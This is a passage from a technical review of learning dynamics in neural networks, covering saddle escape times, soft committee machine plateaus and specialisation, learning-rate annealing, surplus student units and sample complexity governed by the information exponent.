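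A wider hidden layer lets the student fit more noise modes, but the student has barely begun to learn them at the best stopping time. The lowest error therefore depends much more on the teacher and the noise than on the student's size.

The formulas assume a student that starts aligned with the modes of the training data. Lampinen and Ganguli also simulated students with random initial directions. These students reached almost the same lowest error but took slightly longer. The delay was much longer with three hidden layers. For that depth, they had an explicit formula for the time at which a mode reaches a given strength, but had to invert it numerically to find the strength at a given time.

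When the teacher has several modes, gradient descent pushes the strong ones past their best strength while the weak ones are still growing. Lampinen and Ganguli propose computing the best strength of each visible mode from the data's singular values and setting the others to zero. They prove that this never gives a higher error than gradient descent with the best stopping time.

They also calculated when training on a second task helps with the first. The benefit depends on the strengths of the two teachers' modes and on the overlap between their input directions, but not on their output directions. A task at the detection threshold, which is impossible to learn alone, becomes learnable alongside a strong, related task. If the first task is already strong, the second usually interferes unless the two are closely aligned. Simulated networks of leaky ReLU units, which pass negative inputs at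 a reduced slope, showed similar transfer, although nonlinear students began to overfit earlier than linear ones.

### Nonlinear networks with some small layers

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, extended the escape law to networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. Their student has a single output. Its first r layers start with weights of scale ε, and the remaining layers start at ordinary size. Under gradient flow on the population risk, they prove that the escape time is proportional to

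1/Γ for r = 1,

ln(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2, and

1/(Γ ε^(r−2)) for r ≥ 3.

Here Γ is the length of the vector ⟨yξ⟩, the average of the inputs weighted by their labels. The total number of layers affects only the constant of proportionality, so a ten-layer network with two small layers has a logarithmic delay.

The same integral explains this, with r in place of L. Near the saddle, the signals are so small that tanh is almost linear. The ordinary-sized layers hardly move and multiply the signal by a roughly constant factor, while the small layers grow together. In a linear network, the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers is exactly constant, which keeps this growth balanced. In a nonlinear network the difference drifts, and Rawal and DeWeese derived an exact formula for the drift, which depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where σ is the activation function and z is a unit's input. For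 tanh with small z, this expression is about −2z³/3, which is small enough to ignore until the escape.

The theorem does not give the constant of proportionality, so they fitted it at the smallest ε for each r from 1 to 6 and predicted the escape times at larger ε. The predictions closely matched simulations of gradient flow. For r = 4, they also divided the measured time by 1/ε² − 1/ϑ², where ϑ is the weight scale that counts as escape. The quotient should not depend on ε, and it changed by at most 1.2% as ε/ϑ increased from 0.12 to 0.27 for tanh and two other smooth activation functions. At ε/ϑ = 0.6, where the student starts close to the threshold, it was 9% to 10% higher.

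The value of Γ also depends on whether the teacher's hidden units reinforce or cancel one another. With whitened inputs and two equally strong units, widening the angle between their directions from 90° to 150° reduces Γ and lengthens the escape, both by a factor of 2.7. In tests with different angles and input variances, predictions based on Γ had an average error of 0.81%, compared with 38% to 49% for three alternatives that ignored the angles.

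The predictions also held on image data. After fitting the constant in a single MNIST setting, Rawal and DeWeese predicted escape times for other targets and initial scales on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The predictions still held when stochastic gradient descent replaced gradient flow.

The theory covers only the first escape, and only when Γ is positive. Its constants can depend on network width and input dimension. With a single output, ⟨yξ⟩ is one vector, so all the teacher's features begin to emerge together along one direction. The separate steps that Saxe and colleagues described require several outputs. Later steps may still occur as a nonlinear student learns the rest of the teacher, but the escape law does not predict them.

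### Faster learning after the escape

Depth lengthens the initial delay but can speed up the learning that follows. *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) studies a linear teacher without label noise and inputs with unequal variances. Along the i-th direction, the input variance falls as i^(−a) and the teacher's weight as i^(−b). The exponent p = (a + 2b − 1)/a measures how easy the task is. When p is below 1, the teacher has relatively large weights along directions in which the inputs hardly vary.

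Let n be the length of the student's overall weight vector, the product of all its layers. In a balanced network with L weight matrices, this vector changes at a rate proportional to n^(2(L−1)/L). We can absorb this factor into a new time variable T, defined by

dT/dt = n^(2(L−1)/L).

Watanabe and colleagues prove that the loss falls as T^(−p) at every depth. On hard tasks, n² grows as T^(1−p), because the student keeps adding weight along directions of lower and lower variance. T therefore runs faster and faster compared with t, and more so in deeper networks. Integrating the relation between them gives

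loss ∝ t^(−pL/[1 + p(L−1)]) for p < 1.

For p = 0.4, the exponent is 0.40 with one matrix, 0.57 with two and 0.73 with four, so cutting the loss tenfold takes about 316, 56 and 24 times as long. On easy tasks, with p above 1, n stays bounded and the loss falls as t^(−p) at any depth. At p = 1, depth changes only a logarithmic factor.

In these laws, t = 0 is the end of the escape, which takes time of order ln(1/a₀) for L = 2 and a₀^(−(L−2)) for L > 2, as in the single-mode integral. With small initial weights, a deeper student therefore starts improving later and, on a hard task, then improves faster. For p below 1, the same exponents hold with initial weights of ordinary size.

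The result contradicts an earlier prediction by Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) that depth leaves the exponent unchanged. According to Watanabe and colleagues, that prediction relied on a relation between weight growth and learning speed from a two-layer model, which takes a different form in deeper networks. The difference is easy to miss in simulations alone because, with ordinary initial weights, the measured exponents approach their predicted values only as the input dimension grows, and more slowly in deeper networks.

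The loss also fell faster in deeper linear networks trained on a regression task built from CIFAR-5M, a large image dataset, for which p is about 0.48. The loss curves nearly coincided when plotted against T. The evidence is weaker for ReLU networks. Deeper ones reached a lower loss late in training at p = 0.6 but had no consistent advantage at p = 1.4.

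## The committee machine trained on fresh examples

In the deep linear networks of the previous section, the error fell in steps because the teacher's modes had different strengths. A nonlinear student can stall even when all parts of the teacher are equally strong. If its hidden units start nearly alike, they receive nearly the same updates, and for a long time they all learn the same compromise between the teacher's units.

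The standard model of this effect is the soft committee machine of Biehl and Schwarze (1995) and Saad and Solla. Its output is the unweighted sum of its hidden units' outputs.

### The error and the equations

The student has K hidden units with weight vectors J₁ to J_K, and the teacher has M hidden units with weight vectors B₁ to B_M. For an input ξ, student unit i receives xᵢ = Jᵢ·ξ and teacher unit n receives yₙ = Bₙ·ξ. Each unit applies g(x) = erf(x/√2), an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Training changes only the vectors Jᵢ.

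The order parameters are now matrices:

Rᵢₙ = Jᵢ·Bₙ, Qᵢₖ = Jᵢ·Jₖ and Tₙₘ = Bₙ·Bₘ.

They are the covariances of the Gaussian variables xᵢ and yₙ, so they determine the generalisation error. For this choice of g, the average has an explicit form:

ε = (1/π) { Σᵢₖ arcsin[Qᵢₖ/√((1 + Qᵢᵢ)(1 + Qₖₖ))] + Σₙₘ arcsin[Tₙₘ/√((1 + Tₙₙ)(1 + Tₘₘ))] − 2 Σᵢₙ arcsin[Rᵢₙ/√((1 + Qᵢᵢ)(1 + Tₙₙ))] }.

In most of the results below, the teacher's vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. A student with zero weights then has an error of M/6.

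After each example, gradient descent adds (η/N)δᵢξ to Jᵢ, where

δᵢ = g′(xᵢ) [Σₙ g(yₙ) − Σⱼ g(xⱼ)].

The argument that gave two equations for the perceptron now gives

dRᵢₙ/dα = η⟨δᵢyₙ⟩

dQᵢₖ/dα = η⟨δᵢxₖ + δₖxᵢ⟩ + η²⟨δᵢδₖ⟩.

The first-order terms are sums of averages over three Gaussian variables u, v and w with covariances C:

⟨g′(u) v g(w)⟩ = (2/π) [C_vw(1 + C_uu) − C_uv C_uw] / {(1 + C_uu) √[(1 + C_uu)(1 + C_ww) − C_uw²]}.

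The η² term needs a similar average over four variables, which also has an explicit formula, so a computer can evaluate the right-hand sides at each step without estimating any integrals. These right-hand sides are the "analytic solution" of Saad and Solla's *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, but the curves for R and Q still come from integrating the equations numerically. When the teacher and student each have three hidden units, there are 15 equations, nine for R and six for Q.

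### An integrated learning curve

Saad and Solla integrated these 15 equations for η = 0.1. They drew the students' initial squared lengths Qᵢᵢ at random between 0 and 0.5 and started all other overlaps at 10⁻¹² or less.

The error falls quickly at first, from about 0.69 (by the formula above, for a student with all Qᵢᵢ at 0.25 and no overlaps) to about 0.02. During this drop, all nine overlaps with the teacher grow together and stay almost equal, so no student unit specialises in a particular teacher unit. For small inputs the S-shaped curve is nearly a straight line, so the sum of three teacher units behaves much like one unit pointing along B₁ + B₂ + B₃, which three identical student units can imitate well.

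The error then stays almost constant for most of the run, a phase called the symmetric plateau. Eventually one overlap in each row of R starts to grow while the other two shrink, and each student unit comes to copy a different teacher unit. With this specialisation, the error falls again and finally decays exponentially to zero. The tiny initial overlaps determine which student unit copies which teacher unit, but all six pairings are equally good.

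### Formulas at the plateau

The symmetry that causes the plateau also makes it possible to calculate. Saad and Solla dropped the η² term and used an ansatz in which all student units have the same squared length Q, the same overlap C with one another and the same overlap R with every teacher unit. For K = M, the three remaining equations have a fixed point at

Q* = C* = 1/(2K − 1) and R* = 1/√(K(2K − 1)),

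with error

ε* = K/6 − (K²/π) arcsin(1/(2K)).

Since Q* and C* are equal, the student's vectors are identical, and each equals R*(B₁ + … + B_K). For K = 3, Q* is 0.2, R* is 0.26 and the error is 0.0203.

The plateaus in the integrated curves did not quite match the single value given by the formula. They were higher, and their height depended on η. The discrepancy came from the integrated overlap Q, which was larger than predicted by an amount Δ that grew with η, while C matched its predicted value of 0.2. Each student vector had picked up an extra component perpendicular to all the teacher's vectors. These components are typically uncorrelated between units, so they add to Q but not to C.

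Expanding the error in Δ then gave an extra term,

(K/π) √[(2K − 1)/(2K + 1)] Δ,

which is 0.81Δ for K = 3. An excess of only 0.01 would raise the plateau from 0.0203 to 0.0284. (One sentence in the paper has the plateau rising as η decreases, but its own formula and the observed growth of Δ imply the opposite.) The integration thus exposed an effect that the small-η formula leaves out, and a second calculation explained its size.

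To describe the escape, the ansatz must let a student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit differ from its overlaps with the others. Near the fixed point, one such difference grows as exp(ηα/τ), with

τ = (π/2K) (2K − 1)^(1/2) (2K + 1)^(3/2).

The time constant τ is 15.2 for K = 2 and 21.7 for K = 3, and approaches 2πK for large K. The growing difference between the units does not change the error to first order, so the error curve stays flat while they are already separating, and the escape becomes visible in it only late.

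Specialisation needs only a small initial asymmetry, since Saad and Solla derive its growth rate from equations without the η² terms. In their earlier paper on over-parameterised students, Goldt and colleagues instead attribute specialisation to those terms and warn against dropping them. The terms do affect the plateau's height.

### How long the plateau lasts

Because the asymmetry grows exponentially, the length of the plateau is approximately

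(τ/η) ln(a₁/a₀),

where a₀ is the initial difference between overlaps and a₁ is the difference at which specialisation becomes visible. For K = 3 and η = 0.1, τ/η is 217. Taking a₁ = 1, the plateau lasts until α ≈ 6,000 if a₀ is 10⁻¹², the upper end of the range in the paper. In a network with 10,000 inputs, random initial vectors have overlaps of about 1/√N = 0.01, and the same formula gives α ≈ 1,000. (Setting a₁ to 0.26, the plateau value of R, shortens both by about 290.)

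About five sixths of the longer plateau therefore comes from the choice of initial condition. With a random start, a₀ is about 1/√N, so the formula gives a plateau length of about (τ/2η) ln N, and every tenfold increase in N lengthens the plateau by 250 in α. Saad and Solla found in the integrated curves that the plateau's length was proportional to 1/η, as the small-η theory predicts.

The equations for infinite N also describe real networks poorly when training starts near perfect symmetry. Barber, Saad and Sollich (1996) calculated the leading correction for finite N in *Finite-size effects in on-line learning of multilayer neural networks*. They found that random fluctuations matter most when specialisation begins, because a small fluctuation can then determine which unit learns what. In their example, with two student units and one teacher unit, keeping the correction to the error below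 10% requires about N > 25η from a clearly asymmetric start and about N > 50,000η from a more symmetric start with a definite plateau.

The overlaps typically fluctuate by √(η/N), or about 0.003 for N = 10,000 and η = 0.1. Even if such a network started with overlaps of 10⁻¹², the random examples would soon create much larger differences. By the formula above, the student would then escape at α ≈ 1,250 rather than 6,000.

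### Shortening the plateau

The plateau depends on how similar the student's units are and on the teacher's geometry. Inoue, Park and Okada (2002), in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, calculated the escape rate for a student and a teacher with two units each, where the teacher's vectors are separated by an angle κ. Their formula gives a time constant of 15.2 at 90°, which matches Saad and Solla's result, 21 at 60° and 65 at 30°. Escape slows because distinguishing between the teacher's units reduces the student's error less when those units are more similar. The plateau length in their integrated curves grew roughly as κ⁻³.

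They compared this with natural gradient descent, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the network's output distribution rather than its weights. Let λ be the small angle between the two student vectors. Under ordinary gradient descent, λ grows at a rate proportional to λ itself, so a very small initial angle means a very long wait. Under the natural gradient, the rate near the saddle is instead

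dλ/dα = 2η tan²(κ/2)/λ.

The angle grows faster when it is smaller. For a starting angle of zero, integrating this equation gives α = λ²/(4η tan²(κ/2)), so the waiting time no longer diverges as the initial asymmetry shrinks. Numerical integration showed almost no plateau at any teacher angle when η was small enough, and simulations with 1,000 inputs matched these results. However, the method requires inverting a matrix that depends on the input distribution, which a learner must know or estimate.

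Other changes break the symmetry directly. Barber and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the student's units to have different lengths. In their example with two student units and one teacher unit, the student no longer fell into the symmetric phase and learned much faster. In *The role of biases in on-line learning of two-layer networks*, West and Saad (1998) gave each hidden unit an adjustable threshold. In their numerical studies, the symmetric phase nearly disappeared when the teacher's units had different thresholds.

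### Final convergence

After specialisation, the overlaps approach R = Q = 1 between matching units and zero elsewhere. Saad and Solla linearised the full equations, including the η² terms, around this point. They found that the student can reach zero error only if η is below

η_max = (π/K) (75 − 42√3)/(25√3 − 42),

to first order in 1/K. The numerator is exactly √3 times the denominator, so the expression simplifies to √3π/K, or about 1.8 for K = 3. At the plateau, meanwhile, τ grows in proportion to K. If the small-η value of τ remains roughly right at larger η, the value of α needed to escape grows at least as fast as K², since τ/η_max is about 1.15K².

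Below η_max, two decaying modes control how the error falls late in training. The mode that is slower at small η speeds up steadily as η increases. The other also speeds up at first, but then slows down and becomes unstable at η_max. The best learning rate for late training is the one at which both modes' contributions to the error decay equally fast, though this may not be the best rate for the plateau.

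### Students with too few units

If the student has fewer units than the teacher, it can't reach zero error. Its units still specialise, but each also keeps an overlap with the teacher units that no student unit copies. The plateau still has an explicit fixed point. For the final state at small η, Saad and Solla reduced the problem to three unknown overlaps, but found that the remaining equations had no closed-form solution. They solved these equations numerically and constructed approximate formulas in powers of 1/K that matched the numerical results.

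With L = M − K missing units, the approximate final error is

ε* ≈ (L/24πK²) [4K²(π − 3) + 4K(2√3 − 3) + 1].

A student with 10 units and a teacher with 11 would end with an error of about 0.010, and a twelfth teacher unit would double that error. This formula comes from a symmetry argument and numerical results, so it is less certain than the plateau formulas. It is most reliable for large K. At K = 3 and M = 4, it gives an error of 0.017, while inserting the paper's approximate overlaps into the exact error formula gives 0.014.

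### Lowering the learning rate

At a fixed learning rate η, a student with too few units ends slightly above this minimum. Noisy labels have a similar effect on any student, because the student keeps adjusting its weights to the noise. The usual remedy is to lower η as training proceeds, which is called annealing.

Leen, Schottky and Saad, in *Two Approaches to Optimal Annealing*, studied the schedule η = η₀/α^p for a student with as many units as its noisy teacher. They state that the full equations can be solved only by numerical integration. At late times, however, the equations become linear, and the error has an explicit solution. For p below 1, it falls as α^(−p). For p = 1 it falls as 1/α, but only if η₀ exceeds

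π/[4(1/√3 − 1/2)] ≈ 10.2.

This threshold is the same for every K ≥ 2, but it is only 1.36 for a single unit. It is higher for K ≥ 2 because two hidden units can change in opposite ways, so that their effects on the output largely cancel. The gradient corrects such changes only weakly, so a larger η₀ is needed. Leen, Schottky and Saad (1999) call their late-time result in *Optimal asymptotic learning rate* an exact solution, but it is asymptotic in the sense used here.

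Below the threshold, the error falls only as α^(−η₀/10.2). With p = 1 and η₀ = 3, for example, a tenfold reduction in error takes about 2,500 times as many examples. This slow decay may help explain Saad and Solla's earlier finding that, for students with too few units, the error decayed fastest at p = 1/2. In the noisy case, the error also decays faster at p = 1/2 than at p = 1 if η₀ is below about 5, although p = 1 is faster when η₀ is large enough.

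Annealing also should not start too early. Saad and Solla lowered η only after specialisation had begun. Escaping the plateau requires η summed over α to reach about 100 for K = 3 and N = 10,000. Under the schedule η = 10/α, this sum grows only as 10 ln(α/α₀), where α₀ is the start of annealing. A student that began annealing when it reached the plateau would need to see about 22,000 times as many examples as it had seen so far. The late-time theory does not cover this problem because it assumes that specialisation is over. Leen and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the late-time regime often takes prohibitively long. Saad and Rattray computed optimal learning rates for whole training runs in *Globally Optimal Parameters for On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*.

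### Surplus units and noisy labels

More than two decades later, Goldt and colleagues returned to these equations to study students larger than their teachers. They also proved a convergence theorem, though Reents and Urbanczik (1998) had proved long before that the overlaps lose their randomness as N grows.

With error-function units and noiseless labels, the surplus units do not increase the student's final error. For instance, when a student with three units learns from a teacher with two, two of its units copy the teacher's and the third shrinks to zero. When the labels are noisy, the surplus units respond to the noise and add it to the student's output.

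To calculate the final error, Goldt and colleagues needed an ansatz. Their earlier paper explains that they chose one with eight order parameters, because it was the smallest set for which they could close the equations, and because it agreed with numerical integration of the full system. They then expanded around the noiseless solution. For small η, the lengthy result reduces to

ε* ≈ (ησ²/2π)(L + M/√3),

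where σ² is the noise variance and L = K − M is now the number of surplus units. With two teacher units, increasing the student from two to five units makes the final error 3.6 times larger. Single simulations with 784 inputs agreed closely with the full formula.

A simple rule reproduces this result. At small η, the noise causes each hidden unit to add

(ησ²/4) v² ⟨g′(x)²⟩

to the final error, where v is the unit's output weight (1 in a committee machine). A surplus unit with zero weights always sits at the steepest point of the S-shaped curve, where g′² is 2/π. For a unit that has copied a teacher unit, the average is 2/(π√3), because large inputs often take it to the flatter parts of the curve. A surplus unit thus adds √3 times as much error as a useful one. For linear units the slope is always 1, and the rule gives ησ²K/4, which is also Goldt and colleagues' result at small η.

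A smaller η lowers the error, but even with η = 1/K, the error of sigmoidal students rose with the number of surplus units before it levelled off. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, did not help students with surplus units in any of the experiments. The same pattern appeared when Goldt and colleagues used small batches of examples, or MNIST images in place of Gaussian inputs. The pattern reversed when they trained on a small fixed data set, where students with more units than the teacher had the lowest final error.

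### Training the output weights as well

The result also reverses if the student trains its output weights. In one simulation with two teacher units and five student units, two student units copied the first teacher unit and three copied the second. The output weights of each group added up to roughly the teacher's output weight, so the student averaged several noisy copies of each teacher unit. Goldt and colleagues call this the denoising solution. Using it as an ansatz, they found that for one teacher unit with output weight v*, the final error at small η is

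ε* ≈ ησ²v*²/(2√3πK).

Each additional unit now reduces the error because, by the rule above, K copies with output weights v*/K have a total squared output weight of v*²/K. Integrating the equations from random starting points gave final errors that agreed well with the theory, but large students did not always reach the predicted error. Some spent a long time on a plateau where too many units had copied one teacher unit and too few another. The error there was only slightly higher, so little drove the student away.

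In experiments on linear and ReLU networks, Goldt and colleagues found that training both layers gave a final error that did not depend on K. They did not rely on a formula for this result, but the rule may explain it. From small initial weights, gradient descent keeps a unit's output weight close to the length of its input vector, the balance described for deep linear networks. In both kinds of network, the product of these two numbers determines how much the unit contributes. The contributions must add up to the teacher's output, so the sum of v² stays the same however many units there are.

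Fixing the output weights at 1/K did even better in these networks, and the final error decreased with K. The resulting weights were also a fixed point of training both layers, but training from small random weights did not reach it. The final error therefore depends on which of several fixed points the student reaches, and a local calculation around one of them cannot determine which one that will be.

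### ReLU units

ReLU units require different averages from error-function units. Straat and Biehl (2019), in *On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques*, worked out the first-order averages exactly and integrated the learning equations for small η. With two student and two teacher units, the student again reaches a symmetric plateau, where all its overlaps with the teacher are about 0.52. Simulations with 10,000 inputs matched the integrated curves. The asymmetry grows at a rate of 0.24 per unit of ηα, compared with 0.066 for error-function units, so a ReLU student needs less than a third of the time to amplify the same initial difference.

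ReLU and error-function students also use surplus units differently. With three student units and two teacher units, one ReLU unit copied the first teacher unit, while the other two each learned half of the second. A ReLU's output scales with the length of its weight vector, so two student units that point the same way as a teacher unit can split the length of its weight vector in any proportion. There are therefore infinitely many perfect solutions, and the initial conditions determine which one the student reaches. Error-function units cannot split a teacher unit this way, so the third unit's weights shrank to zero. When the student had only two units and the teacher three, one ReLU unit mainly copied a single teacher unit, and the other combined the remaining two.

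The η² term was harder to calculate for ReLU because the average over four variables had no known closed formula. Citton, Richert and Biehl (2024), in *On-line Learning Dynamics in Layered Neural Networks with Arbitrary Activation Functions*, developed a method based on Hermite polynomials, which are suited to Gaussian averages. They replaced the averages with series and kept about ten terms. At small η, the method works for almost any activation function, and the student and teacher can have different ones. Students with activation functions similar to ReLU learned a ReLU teacher with little error, while students using the error function levelled off at a higher error.

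Citton, Richert and Biehl (2025), in *The Role of the Learning Rate in Layered Neural Networks*, extended the series to the η² term for ReLU networks. Their student and teacher had two units each, with one teacher vector longer than the other. They had no exact formula to check the truncation against, so they compared the integrated curves with ten simulations at η = 1 and found good agreement. As η increased, the plateau became shorter but higher, as in error-function networks.

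Small-η theory does not predict the behavior seen at larger η. Above η ≈ 1.2175, the error rose for a while during training before it fell again. The fixed point behind the plateau disappeared at η ≈ 1.2545, and above η ≈ 1.2575 the weights grew without limit. The error diverged with them, which cannot happen with error-function units because their outputs are bounded. These thresholds come from numerical work on one teacher, and there is no formula for how they depend on K or on the teacher's geometry.

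Specialisation also occurs in equilibrium theories of batch learning, where the number of examples takes the place of time. In *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr (1998) found phase transitions that they describe as the counterparts of online plateaus and attribute to the same symmetry. According to *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026), the transition is gradual for ReLU units and abrupt for sigmoidal ones. These results concern the typical state after training, so they do not show how long a plateau lasts.

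### Slow convergence with duplicate units

Error-function students can use all their units if their outputs are scaled appropriately. Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021), in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, multiplied the teacher's output by 1/√M and the student's by √M/K, and trained only the first layer. If K is a multiple of M, equal groups of student units can then copy each teacher unit. The scaling also divides the effective learning rate by K, which makes the plateau K times as long, but the plateau's height depends only on M.

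In the numerical integration, the error decayed exponentially at the end of training when K = M = 2, but with more student units it unexpectedly ended up falling only as 1/α². Richert and colleagues used the integrated overlaps to construct an ansatz for four student units and two teacher units, then linearised the equations around the perfect solution. Two of the four eigenvalues were negative, about −0.011η and −0.11η, as exponential decay requires, but the other two were exactly zero.

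The zero eigenvalues belong to what physicists call soft modes. Suppose two student units copy the same teacher unit, and one shifts by a small vector while the other shifts by its opposite. To first order, their combined output does not change, so the linearised equations contain nothing to bring them back. If Λ is the size of the shift, the output changes only by an amount of order Λ², and the squared error is of order Λ⁴. Gradient flow then gives

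dΛ/dt ∝ −Λ³,

so Λ falls as t^(−1/2) and the error as t^(−2). Richert and colleagues obtained the same powers by expanding the equations to third order, and their predicted overlaps agreed with the numerical ones.

Duplicates thus make the final approach much slower when the labels are clean, but they lower the final error when the labels are noisy. For a noise variance of 0.01 and η = 1, the integrated final error fell roughly as 1/K for students with K = 2, 4 and 6 units. This matches the improvement that Goldt and colleagues found when training both layers, so the scaling of the output is enough to produce it.

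## How long learning takes to begin from a random start

The committee machine's plateau lengthens with the logarithm of the input dimension N, because the student starts with random overlaps of about 1/√N and amplifies them exponentially. With other teachers the overlap grows much more slowly at first, and the delay increases as a power of N. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) shows that for a teacher with one hidden direction, a single whole number called the information exponent determines which of these happens.

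### One hidden direction

The teacher computes y = B·ξ and outputs f(y), possibly with noise. The student computes x = J·ξ and outputs f(x) with the same f, so it only has to learn the direction B. B and J both have length 1, and the training procedure rescales J to length 1 after every step. The only remaining order parameter is the overlap J·B, which papers on this problem usually call m.

To find how the error depends on m, we can expand f in Hermite polynomials. The first four are 1, x, (x² − 1)/√2 and (x³ − 3x)/√6. Under a standard normal distribution, each has a mean square of 1 and different ones are uncorrelated. The Hermite coefficient u_j is the average of f(x) times the j-th polynomial. When x and y have correlation m, the j-th polynomial of x times the j-th polynomial of y averages to m^j, while products of different polynomials average to zero. Apart from label noise, the mean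 squared error is therefore

2 Σ_j u_j² (1 − m^j),

and gradient flow on the sphere gives

dm/dt = 2(1 − m²) Σ_j j u_j² m^(j−1).

Since m starts at about 1/√N, the lowest power of m dominates early learning. The information exponent k is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which u_j is not zero. Near the start,

dm/dt ≈ 2k u_k² m^(k−1).

This is the escape equation of a deep linear network, with k in place of the number of weight matrices and 1/√N as the starting value. The same integral gives the dependence on N:

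| Information exponent | Example of f | Flow time before learning begins | Examples needed, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, x³, sigmoid, ReLU | constant | N |
| 2 | x², absolute value | ln N | N |
| 3 | x³ − 3x | √N | N² |
| k ≥ 3 | k-th Hermite polynomial | N^((k−2)/2) | N^(k−1) |

Increasing N from 10,000 to a million makes the flow time 1.5 times longer for k = 2, 10 times longer for k = 3 and 100 times longer for k = 4. Small changes to f can have large effects on the flow time by changing k. The function x³ has k = 1 because it equals (x³ − 3x) + 3x, which includes the linear term 3x. Subtracting that term raises k to 3.

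The sign of the initial overlap also matters when k is odd and at least 3. The right-hand side is then positive on both sides of zero, so a student that starts with m < 0 moves towards zero and slows down there. The times in the table are for a positive start. For even k, the student can learn either B or −B, which give the same outputs if f is even.

If the student uses a different function g, with Hermite coefficients v_j, the products u_j v_j replace u_j². Ben Arous and colleagues give an example in which the error is a constant minus m² plus m⁴. The student begins to learn as usual for k = 2 but stops at m = 1/√2, where this error is lowest. If the teacher uses x² − 1 and the student uses x, all the products vanish, so the error does not depend on m and the student never finds the teacher. Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026) explain in *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer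 neural networks* that one unit is enough when f is known, but an unknown f requires a two-layer student.

### The number of examples

As before, reaching flow time t at learning rate η takes tN/η examples. For k = 3, assuming a fixed η gives an estimate of about N^(3/2) examples, but the table lists N². The table's count is higher because η must shrink as N grows to limit sampling noise.

Each example pushes J in a mostly random direction, by a distance of about η/√N. Rescaling J to length 1 then reduces m by a fraction of about η²/N. Since N/η examples make up one unit of flow time, the early equation becomes

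dm/dt ≈ c m^(k−1) − Cηm,

where c and C do not depend on N. For k = 2, both terms are proportional to m, so a small enough constant η works at any N. For k ≥ 3, growth wins at m ≈ 1/√N only if η is below about N^(−(k−2)/2). The flow time is N^((k−2)/2), and dividing by this η and multiplying by N gives N^(k−1) examples.

Noise also moves m directly, because part of each random push points along B. After n examples, these pushes add up to about η√n/N. For the values just given, that is about 1/√N, the same size as the initial overlap. With a larger η, the noise would exceed the initial overlap before the student could amplify it.

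Ben Arous and colleagues proved that the numbers of examples in the table suffice, up to logarithmic factors, for m to approach 1. They also proved a nearly matching lower bound, but for k ≥ 3 it assumes a learning rate small enough to control the noise. For any bounded learning rate, their argument gives a weaker lower bound of about N^(k/2).

Once m reaches a fixed value such as 0.1, the rest of the learning takes only about N examples, whatever k is. For k ≥ 2, a large network therefore uses almost all of its data in the initial search. In simulations with N = 3,000, the runs lasted 300,000 examples for x² and 90 million for x³ − 3x. The runs stayed near m = 0 for most of these examples, and the point at which they left varied widely. When the students started from m = 0.5, both learned quickly and closely followed the deterministic curve.

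### Phase retrieval learned online

The case f(x) = x² is called phase retrieval, because squaring removes the sign, or phase, of the teacher's sum. It occurs in X-ray crystallography and astronomical imaging. Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping mediocrity*, calculated how many examples online learning needs, including the constant factors that the general theory leaves open. With the loss defined as half the squared error and label noise of variance σ², a student of fixed length obeys

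dm/dt = m[4(1 − 6η)(1 − m²) − 2ησ²].

The terms containing η describe the shrinkage caused by sampling noise, now with exact coefficients. Without label noise, the student can learn only if η is below 1/6.

To find when the error has fallen by a fraction T, Arnaboldi and colleagues either integrate this equation numerically or linearise it around m = 0. It also has a closed-form solution, since m² obeys the logistic equation and follows the same S-shaped curve as a mode in a two-layer linear network. Their linearised formula is

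t ≈ ln(TN + 1 − T)/[8(1 − 6η) − 4ησ²].

A smaller η shortens the flow time needed, but each example then advances the flow by less. The number of examples, tN/η, is lowest at η = 1/(12 + σ²), half the largest learning rate at which m can grow. With noiseless labels, this minimum is about 3N ln(TN). For N = 3,000, halving the error would take about 66,000 examples.

This estimate is somewhat too low for two reasons. First, it puts the average squared initial overlap into the logarithm instead of averaging the escape times. Some students start unusually close to m = 0 and take much longer to escape, so averaging the times adds about 1.27 to the logarithm. Second, the linearised equation ignores the factor 1 − m², and including it adds another 0.69 when T = 1/2. The two corrections raise the estimate to about 83,000.

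### Leaving zero overlap

In the limit of infinite N, a random student starts at m = 0, and for k ≥ 2 it stays there under the deterministic equation. A finite network escapes because of its random initial overlap and the noise in its examples. Both effects are of order 1/√N, so describing them requires the rescaled overlap z = √N m.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, derived equations for such magnified quantities. When the learning rate is fixed and the step size is η/N, the overlap near zero typically follows

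dz = rz dt + s dW,

where W is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. This is called an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. If r is negative, z keeps fluctuating around zero. If r is positive, any deviation tends to grow.

In their simplest example, a student looks for a hidden direction in a series of noisy matrices with signal strength λ. At a learning rate of η = 1, r = 4(λ − 1). In simulations with N = 1,500, the overlap hovered around zero at λ = 0.8 and escaped at λ = 1.2. For other learning rates, their equations give a threshold of λ = η. Gradient flow, which corresponds to η → 0, therefore escapes at any positive signal strength, while online learning at a fixed rate can remain trapped.

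*Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (Rangriz, 2025) extends this analysis to teachers with one hidden direction and students whose length can change. For k ≥ 3 and a step size of order 1/N, r is always negative once the length has settled. This is the same shrinkage that forces η to fall with N. For k = 2, r can have either sign. In phase retrieval with the full squared error as the loss, r approaches 8 at small learning rates. It becomes negative only if the label noise variance exceeds 4 and η lies in a narrow range. Without label noise, raising η above about 0.09 instead makes the student's length grow without limit.

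When r is positive, sampling noise mostly acts like a slightly larger initial overlap. If z starts with variance v₀, its variance at time t is

(v₀ + s²/2r) exp(2rt) − s²/2r.

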